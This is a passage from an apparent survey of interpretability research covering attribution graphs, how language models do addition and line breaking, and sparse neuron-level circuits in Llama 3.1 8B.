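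Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but leave substantial room for improvement. Their successful case studies tested only coarse claims. They usually changed a whole group of features, checked whether the others rose or fell, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These experiments provide little support for the exact edge sizes in a graph. As a precaution against fitting the story to the results, Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because those do not depend on the transcoder's account of the layers in between.

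### What the graphs leave out

**Attention.** In the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?", the correct answer, 1945, is option B. The graph for Haiku's answer shows that the model outputs "B" because of a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, which interventions showed were crucial. They suspect that these features attract attention from the heads that fetch the answer, but the graph leaves this step out. They report many cases in which holding attention patterns fixed made a graph essentially useless.

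The gap also affects some of the successful examples. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", features for opposites turn the concept of smallness into largeness. Lindsey and colleagues found that these features seem to do this by changing which positions attention heads attend to. The computed graph is therefore missing the edge central to the explanation, so they had to add it as a dotted line.

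Ameisen and colleagues suggest filling this gap by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. This is possible because the head computes the score by multiplying queries with keys. But the number of pairs makes the method difficult to use, since 235 active features at each position give about 55,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also jointly produce an effect, in which case examining them one at a time could mislead.

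An error node sends edges to later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts in error nodes. With one transcoder per layer, the figure was 37%. The errors are worst on unusual text. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in a jumble of misspelled words and random capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal, which people who check models for safety would want to know.

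**Inactive features.** Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are at zero, so they do not appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method requires the researcher to think of a suitable comparison, whereas one attraction of the graphs is that they need no hypothesis in advance.

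Researchers grouped the features in the simplified diagrams by hand, and the features are often more specific than the group labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a node labelled "say 'during'" would have to contain different features on different prompts. Larger transcoders made the features even more specific. The researchers tried to form the groups automatically, but no method produced all the ones they needed. They also did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because they deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The completeness scores in the table above therefore do not apply to these diagrams, which are the ones most readers see.

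### How often a graph explains an answer

Lindsey and colleagues give a rough impression that attribution graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that the published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They are also experts who built the method and chose the prompts, so it is hard to tell how often the method would help someone who needs to explain a particular mistake.

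Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied such mistakes with another kind of graph. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have let the model continue correctly. They could then divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens and the hidden values, to study why the model preferred the wrong one.

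Only about a fifth of the failures passed this filter, with the share ranging from 17% for tool-using tasks to 41% for mathematics. In most of the others, no single replacement token led the model to a correct answer. An explanation that starts from one output token can explain little of a mistake that builds up over many steps.

A node in these graphs is the whole vector at one token and one layer. Such nodes need no transcoder, so they make it possible to study prompts of more than 12,000 tokens, but they have no labels. In one example, a model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First", the next word of its instructions. In the graph, support for the bracket rises sharply at layer 16, before "First" gains more in layers 18, 20 and 23. This shows where the wrong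 token overtook the right one, but not what those layers computed. A graph of features might show that, if the features had clear labels.

Tan and colleagues first checked whether a simple heatmap of the input tokens explained the failure, and turned to the graph only if it did not. On three of the benchmarks, the heatmap alone explained most failures. In a typical example, a model used a comma after being told not to, and the heatmap shows that the word "commas" in the instruction did not make a comma less likely. In mathematics, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

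The annotators went on to sort about 18 of 21 instruction-following failures, 12 of 19 programming failures and 5 of 16 mathematics failures by type, which suggests how large these shares were. What counted as an explanation was also partly a matter of judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in 71% of the instruction-following cases on whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained the failure, but in only about half of the mathematics and programming cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of cases in a later round on programming.

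## Addition and line breaking, where one graph per prompt hides the rule

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x) \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

On the input 3, $h_2$ is zero, so the attribution graph contains only the path from $x$ through $h_1$ to $y$. Every node and edge in it is correct, but the graph fits both the rule "return the input" and the rule "drop the minus sign". You would need a second graph, for a negative input, to tell the rules apart.

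In a 2025 review of work on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". An execution trace records the steps a program took on one run, while the program itself covers every possible run. According to the review, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it cannot directly show how the model computes x + y for any x and y.

### Addition with a lookup table

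In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". In outline:

```
"ends in 6" ──┐
              ├──> "_6 + _9" ──────> "sum ends in 5" ──┐
"ends in 9" ──┘                                        │

├──> 95
"about 30" ───┐                                        │
              ├──> rough lookup ───> "sum about 92" ───┘
"about 59" ───┘
```

One path works out the last digit and another the rough size (the full graph also has a path of intermediate precision). On the last-digit path, the feature "_6 + _9" acts like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The rough-size path puts the sum near 92, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

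The model needs such entries because a single feature can't be active for every pair of digits that adds up to 5 without also being active for other pairs. The feature's input is a part that depends on the first digit plus a part that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs of problems use the same digits in the same places. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for one particular pair of digits avoids this problem, and a later feature can then combine all the pairs with the same sum. Ordinary neurons have the same limitation, so the intermediate step is not just a product of the transcoder.

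Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing "ends in 6" weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and the researchers warn against reading much into these digits. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but they provide little evidence about what happens when one of them fails.

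To label the features, Ameisen and colleagues used plots of each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, as well as the graph of 36 + 59. Features that depend on the sum form diagonal stripes in these plots, and those that depend on last digits form grids. Much of what a reader learns about the general method therefore comes from the other 9,999 problems.

### Addition by rotation

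Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the activations instead of a graph. They studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. When they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, they found patterns in the residual stream that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, they also found a component that grows steadily with the number. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and proposed that the model represents a number $n$ by a linear transformation of

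$$B(n) = \left[n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \dots\right] \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

This list has nine entries, one for $n$ itself and two for each period. The cosine and sine for each period $T$ together place the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every $T$ numbers. Combining a circle with the steadily growing $n$ makes a helix.

To add two numbers on such a clock, we add their angles. At period 10, each step of 1 turns the hand by 36 degrees, and at period 100 by 3.6 degrees:

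| Number | Angle at period 10 | Angle at period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 324° | 212.4° |
| Total, less full turns | 180° | 342° |
| 95 | 180° | 342° |

The period of 100 would be enough if it were read with perfect precision, but an error of 5 degrees at that period moves the answer by 1.4, from 95 to about 96. The same error at period 10 moves the answer by only 0.14. The shorter period therefore gives the last digit, and the longer one gives the tens digit.

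The model stores cosines and sines, not angles, and adding these does not add the angles. At period 10, 36 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 has (0.81, −0.59). The cosine of the combined angle is

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = -0.65 - 0.35 = -1$$

and the sine is 0, which is the position of 5 on the clock. This calculation requires multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing activations in GPT-J. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activation for the right number. A fit with the same number of dimensions, chosen only to capture as much variance as possible, raised the logit by 6.13, and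 a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

They also traced the computation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads bring both helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They could not determine how the MLPs combine the helices, though they suspect the model uses the formula above. The helix also worked less well than the variance-based fit on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the model may represent numbers with more than a helix.

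### Whether the two accounts conflict

The experiments used different models, so they do not test the accounts against each other. The methods described in both accounts give the right answer on ordinary sums, so accuracy cannot distinguish them either.

Ameisen and colleagues regard the accounts as complementary. The rough-size and last-digit paths resemble calculations at a long and a short period, and some of the important features look like neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with cosines. Lookup features may carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The rotation would then describe what the MLPs compute, and the lookup table how they compute it, but neither paper shows this for a single model. The match is also incomplete, because Haiku has features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which a few repeating waves cannot describe.

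### How sparse features cut up a curve

A model's attribution graph may look like a lookup table even if the model uses a rotation. Suppose a model stores a quantity as a point on a circle, and a sparse dictionary has four features, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A point at 30 degrees has coordinates (0.87, 0.5), so the dictionary reconstructs it exactly with activations of 0.87 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second. No point needs more than two active features, which suits a method that penalises activity.

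Now suppose the next layer rotates every point by 90 degrees. This is one rule on the circle, but a graph of features needs four edges to represent it, from 0 to 90, 90 to 180, 180 to 270, and 270 to 0. The graph for any one prompt shows at most two of them. Even a reader who sees all four cannot tell from the graph that the features lie 90 degrees apart.

Lindsey and colleagues write in their review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

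Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found similarly narrow features in another task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across different starting years. Goodfire selected features from the graph for 1711 and tested them on about 100 starting years. One contributed only for starting years between 1706 and 1714, and another only for 1711. Others favoured large numbers whatever the starting year. A reader could not tell from the 1711 graph alone which of these features belong to a general rule for comparing numbers.

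### Deciding when to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues went from a feature graph to a more general rule. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. In their main example, the limit is about 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, because it would bring the line to only 46.

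People can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model receives only token numbers, which do not show how long words are. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the limit. These distance features and features for the word "aluminum" together activate features that predict a line break.

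Gurnee and colleagues then wrapped many texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters and ran the model on them. They found ten features for the character count, each active over its own stretch of the line, with about two active at a time. They also averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisted curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten features lie along this curve, and blending neighbouring ones reproduces it closely, apart from slight kinks. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar stretches, so the division is not arbitrary.

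A straight-line fit to the activations would not have revealed the curve, because it predicts the character count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). But if the model stored 150 counts along a single line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the activations became very large. A curve through six dimensions leaves more room between the counts.

### What the geometry explains

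The gain is clearest for the step that compares the character count with the line limit. This step happens in attention, which ordinary attribution graphs hold fixed, so Gurnee and colleagues had to split an attention head's score into contributions from pairs of features. The strongest pair was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and "the current character count is 35–50". A full description in this form would list many such pairs.

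The model represents the current character count along one curve and the line width along another. The head's weights apply a single rotation to one curve relative to the other, lining up each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain, whatever the width. This rotation raised the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths from at most about 0.25 to close to 1, while a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

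A single head leaves some distances ambiguous; one head, for example, responds similarly when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of all the heads' outputs separates the relevant distances. Gurnee and colleagues report that after finding one such head, they correctly predicted that there had to be more.

Near the end of the model, the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't about 91% of the time.

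### Testing the account of line breaking

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions of the count curve from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, and the probability of a line break changed accordingly. Making the replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

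These experiments show that the model uses the information in those dimensions. They are not evidence for the curve over the ten features, because the features lie in almost the same dimensions. The evidence for the geometric rule comes mainly from the heads' weights, where one transformation aligns the count with the width across the whole range.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction about inputs they had not studied before. Some counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to "@@", which can mark a place where the count should restart in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion. They also tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate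 effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly from code, disrupted it substantially. Pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is strong evidence that the heads matter for counting in the full model, though it does not test the shape of the curve.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models. Gemma-2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B all had smooth, ordered curves for position in the line, while GPT-2's was much less clear. GPT-2 models also predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. These results make the curve less likely to be peculiar to Haiku. But T-Tech measured activations without intervening on them. All the texts had lines of 150 characters, so the study could not test whether the models compare the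 count with different line widths.

### Merging graphs, sharing weights and drawing curves

Lindsey and colleagues suggest in their review that future methods could automatically merge the graphs of many prompts. Goodfire suggests that combining feature scores over many prompts might remove distracting features from its graph. Merging would help with the absolute-value network, where two graphs together contain both halves of the rule.

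Merging graphs would help less for addition. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so a complete merged graph could show the whole lookup table, but someone would still have to notice that the entries follow one rule. Merging also requires a way to tell which features play the same role in different graphs. The twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" had no "during" feature in common, so matching identical features would not be enough. Researchers can also combine explanations of single inputs through components of the model's weights, a method described later.

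An edge in an attribution graph is an activation multiplied by a virtual weight. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that for transcoders, only the activation depends on the input, while the virtual weight between two features in different layers is fixed. We could therefore draw the fixed weights once and use them for every prompt.

The difficulty is that millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them which never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by adjusting the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ according to how often they are active together:

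$$V'_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{E[a_ia_j]}{E[a_j]}$$

Here $E$ is an average over many texts. The adjusted weight is 0 if $V_{ij}$ is 2 but the features are never active together, and 0.5 if $V_{ij}$ is 0.1 but $a_i$ is 5 whenever $j$ is active. More of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But a tiny weight can become important just because two features often occur together, as in the second example. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the method does not handle inhibition well.

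For addition, the researchers avoided most of the interference by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining edges were easy to interpret, and they formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59, leading from the numbers through lookup features to sums. This is the most direct way to get from a single graph to a general rule for x + y, but it works because the researchers had already chosen a narrow task. It also leaves out connections through attention, which brings the two numbers together. The strength of those connections still depends on the prompt.

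In a graph of the line-breaking study, a node could be a whole curve and an edge could be a rotation. This gives the shortest description of the rule, but finding it takes a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without features and made little progress. They did not know that they had to distinguish the character count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only at line breaks. They found both quantities by studying features, but dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on texts wrapped at known widths.

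The method also needs a quantity to sort the activations by, such as a character count or a two-digit number, and many concepts don't have one. Lindsey and colleagues propose training new replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that find such curves automatically. They still relied on features alone for the parts of line breaking that depend on meaning, such as predicting that the next word is "aluminum".

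## A graph of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The graphs of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Claude 3.5 Haiku use learned features as their main nodes. Researchers accepted these features' reconstruction errors because they believed that a model's own neurons make poor nodes. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, a graph of neurons should be far too large to read.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They found circuits of neurons that were about as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. They attribute the worse results of earlier work to researchers taking their "neurons" from the wrong place in the MLP and scoring them with an imprecise method.

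### Where in the MLP to take the numbers

Llama's MLPs are *gated*, which means that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input $x$:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{gate}x) \odot W_{up}x \qquad \text{output} = W_{down}h$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ grows. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, and $h$ holds their activations. The matrix $W_{down}$ then maps these activations to the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

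Earlier comparisons used the mixed outputs as their "neurons". If only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and its outgoing weights to four output coordinates are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, it adds 1, −0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 to them. A graph of activations needs one node to record this, while a graph of outputs needs four, and could need thousands in Llama. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because, unlike the outputs, they have a privileged basis.

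The choice also affects which layers appear in the graph. The highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, so a graph of them would mostly show the end of the computation. The highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model.

### Scoring every neuron with one backward pass

Marks and colleagues had estimated the effect of each node by averaging its gradient over ten points, which takes ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues replaced this with RelP, short for relevance patching, which takes one. RelP runs the model normally and changes only the calculation of the gradients, where it treats three things as constants:

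- the weights that each attention head gives to other positions
- the number by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size
- the factor $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU

The score of a neuron with activation $v(x)$ on the input $x$ is

$$\text{RelP}_v(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ measures the output and the gradient is the simplified one. If the researchers have a second prompt for comparison, they multiply the gradient by the change in activation between the two prompts instead.

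The attention patterns are fixed, as in the Haiku graphs, but every activation comes from the original model, so the graph needs no error nodes.

Another correction is needed because a gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. Suppose they are $x$ and $3x$, so the activation is $3x^2$. At $x = 2$, the activation and the gradient are both 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 24, twice the true value. A path through three such MLPs would get eight times its true credit. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these multiplications, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

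Like other gradient scores, these scores can differ from the effect of removing a neuron. Arora and colleagues therefore used them only to choose neurons, then tested their choice by ablation in the original model.

*RelP* (2025), which arrived at the same method at about the same time, provides separate evidence that the scores are useful. It compared the method, which it calls RelP, with simpler gradient scores in eight models. RelP came closer to the measured effects of swapping activations, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The advantage is less clear when the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. On a benchmark of such circuits in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and an older method based on ordinary gradients, compared with 0.74 for choosing at random.

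### Faithfulness and completeness as formulas

Let $m$ be the model's margin for the right answer, averaged over many sentences. For a sentence that should continue with "are", this is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The researchers measure it in four conditions:

- $m(M)$: the full model runs normally.
- $m(C)$: only the neurons in the circuit $C$ run normally, and all others stay at their average activation.
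- $m(\bar{C})$: the circuit's neurons stay at their average, and all others run normally.
- $m(\varnothing)$: all neurons stay at their average.

The two scores are

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the margin is 5 in the full model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 1.4, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. In the graphs of Anthropic's research model, "completeness" meant something else, and higher was better.

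Completeness detects backups that faithfulness misses. In the four-neuron exclusive-or network, with accuracy as $m$ and removed neurons set to zero, the counting pair has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other pair still gets every answer right when the counting pair is removed.

Both formulas average over the sentences before dividing, so a margin that is too large on one sentence can offset one that is too small on another. A faithfulness of 1 therefore does not guarantee that the circuit matches the model on every sentence.

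### Subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used the agreement task from Marks and colleagues, which has four sentence patterns. The shortest contrasts "The parents" with "The parent", and a longer one contrasts "The secretaries near the cars" with "The secretary near the cars". They chose the neurons for each pattern using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 new pairs.

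With the older scoring method, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs but still somewhat larger than circuits of features. RelP closed the gap with features, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers count a neuron separately at each word, so a five-word prompt involves about 2.3 million activations. The circuit includes fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them.

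The 100-fold difference also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Neurons in Gemma remained competitive even against a sparse autoencoder with four times as many features. Llama and Gemma both have gated MLPs, and Arora and colleagues speculate that gating helps keep activations sparse. If so, neurons might work less well in older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates.

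These 200 neurons explain a narrow part of what the model does. The two sentences in a pair differ only in grammatical number, so neurons that behave the same way in both get a score near zero. The circuit can show how the model predicts "are" rather than "is", or the reverse, but not why it predicts a verb at all. The attention heads also keep running during the test, so they can still move information between words, although the count of 200 doesn't include them.

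Researchers often have no matching sentence for a real prompt, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test with scores from single sentences. Activations again needed considerably fewer nodes than the alternatives, whether the team replaced the removed neurons with averages or with zeros, so the result is less likely to depend on one kind of ablation.

### About 100,000 edges

A list of neurons is not yet a graph. To score an edge, Arora and colleagues calculate how much a source neuron $s$ contributes to the activation $v_t$ of a target neuron $t$, and then how much of the target's own score this contribution accounts for:

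$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{v_t}\,\text{RelP}_t$$

If the source contributes 1 to a target whose activation is 4, it supplies a quarter of the activation. If the target's score for the output is 0.8, the edge gets a quarter of that, 0.2. Dividing by the activation is useful because a gated neuron can be active in the negative direction. A contribution of −1 to an activation of −4 is also a quarter, so the edge gets the same value.

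They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to about 500,000 possible connections, and kept the edges with the largest flow. The best results came from counting only direct effects, which don't pass through other MLP neurons on the way. With about 100,000 edges, the circuit reached a faithfulness of over 80%. (They describe this as 10% of the candidates, although it is 20% of the maximum they give.)

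Looking at each of these edges for five seconds would take a person about 139 hours. The quotation-mark circuit in the weight-sparse model had 9 edges, while even the 200-neuron circuit could have up to 19,900.

The word "sparse" in the paper's title therefore describes the nodes much better than the edges. A small set of neurons can reproduce the model's choice of verb, but they do so through a very large number of small influences. The researchers had to leave out most of these influences to make the drawing readable.

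### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues tried this with a question from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Haiku: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could reach "Austin" in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it could use a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin. The transcoder graph of Haiku suggested that Haiku takes the two steps.

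For this experiment, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that received at least 0.5% of the total credit. This left 257 neurons. From these they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
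|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| State | 6 | states in several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

These groups match the ones from Haiku, which the researchers found striking because both the model and the type of node are different. But part of the match comes from how they chose the neurons. They knew the earlier groups and selected neurons by their descriptions, so they were likely to find ones that fitted. Some fit only loosely, such as the "Dallas" neuron, which responds mainly to Houston.

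Steering is a better test because the model's answer does not depend on how anyone described the neurons. The researchers multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering every group except "state" changed the most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a capital, but of another state. This is good evidence that the model represents "which state" separately from "name a capital", since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not require that separation.

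The failure of the "state" group is harder to interpret, because these six neurons may contribute little, or others among the remaining 234 may make up for them. The researchers also tried six factors but published effects from only some of them, and they did not steer groups of unrelated neurons for comparison. The experiment tested how each group affects the answer, but not the edges between groups, such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas".

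### One neuron that turns a capital into a state

The most specific result concerns one neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. It matters when its activation is negative, and its description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, changing this neuron alone made the state the most likely answer instead of the capital, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin".

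In Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a graph of learned features for almost the same prompt gave a similar result. Suppressing the group of features for "capital" also made the model answer "Texas". For this step, suppressing one of the model's own neurons had much the same effect as suppressing a group of learned features.

The test covers many states, so the neuron's role is not specific to Dallas. But all 50 questions have the same form and concern American states. We don't know whether the neuron would also affect the model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" If it did, the label "state capitals" would be too narrow.

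The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall*, an independent study, gives some further support for working with individual neurons. In about 20 hours of experiments on Gemma-2-2B, its author found that the neurons with the largest causal effects often behaved similarly across prompts, for example by tracking an entity. The author concludes that sparsity is helpful but not strictly necessary for limited kinds of interpretation, and is unsure how far this extends.

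### Ready-made descriptions

The graph's nodes are neurons in the model, but a language model wrote their descriptions. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published these descriptions, which cover every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. For each neuron, a second model tried to predict the activations from each of 20 candidate descriptions, and the researchers kept the description that gave the best predictions. They say the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics.

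This procedure rewards a description of when a neuron is active, but a reader of a graph wants to know what the neuron does to the output, and the two can be very different. Arora and colleagues found examples in a study of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose scores separate the sums ending in that digit from all the others. One neuron's score was higher for a sum ending in 1 than for a random other sum 99.9% of the time, yet its description mentions the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, for sums ending in 7, has a description about years such as 2017, which at least hints at its role.

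The researchers found neurons of this kind for all ten last digits. As a check, they also looked for neurons that respond to the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which shouldn't matter for adding decimal numbers, and found none. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be accidents of searching through so many candidates. But choosing nodes by their descriptions, as they did for Dallas, would have missed most of these neurons.

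The agreement task had the same problem. The researchers read the texts that activate one neuron in layer 17 most strongly and found plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. But the automatic description for the same direction of activity refers to "words indicating qualities or categories".

### What the hand selection leaves out

Before drawing any graphs for the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset and at many positions. They considered these neurons uninformative because they are always active. They would hardly have noticed such neurons in the agreement task, because its scores depend on the difference between two sentences, and an activation that is the same in both cancels out.

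The removed neurons include some of those with the most influence. Several of them remain in the results of another experiment, in which the model guesses a user's gender from a remark such as one about lifting heavy weights at the gym. Six had average scores between about 6% and 14% of the total, while a neuron needed only 0.5% to enter a graph. These percentages can't be added up, because the same credit passes through neurons in several layers. Like the neurons in Yavuz's study of capital cities, the removed neurons seem to supply a strong and nearly constant signal that the model needs for any answer. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to explain why the answer is "Austin" and not "Houston".

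Selecting 23 of the 257 neurons removes 91% of a graph that the algorithm had already pruned. The criterion is how easily a person can understand a neuron's description, so the result is bound to look readable. The paper reports no faithfulness score for the 23 neurons or for the full 257, and the near-perfect agreement scores come from another task and from the base version of the model.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions. The same researchers later developed *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline meant to provide both.

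### The case for learned features

Someone could accept all the agreement results and still prefer learned features, because features are meant to be interpretable as well as to give small circuits. A polysemantic neuron can be one of the 200 that matter for a sentence and still respond to unrelated things in other sentences. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates in one direction for the English word "it" and in the opposite direction for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues agree that neurons tend to be less interpretable than features. Their results are stronger evidence against the conclusion that neurons are useless as nodes than against the earlier claim that few neurons have one clean meaning.

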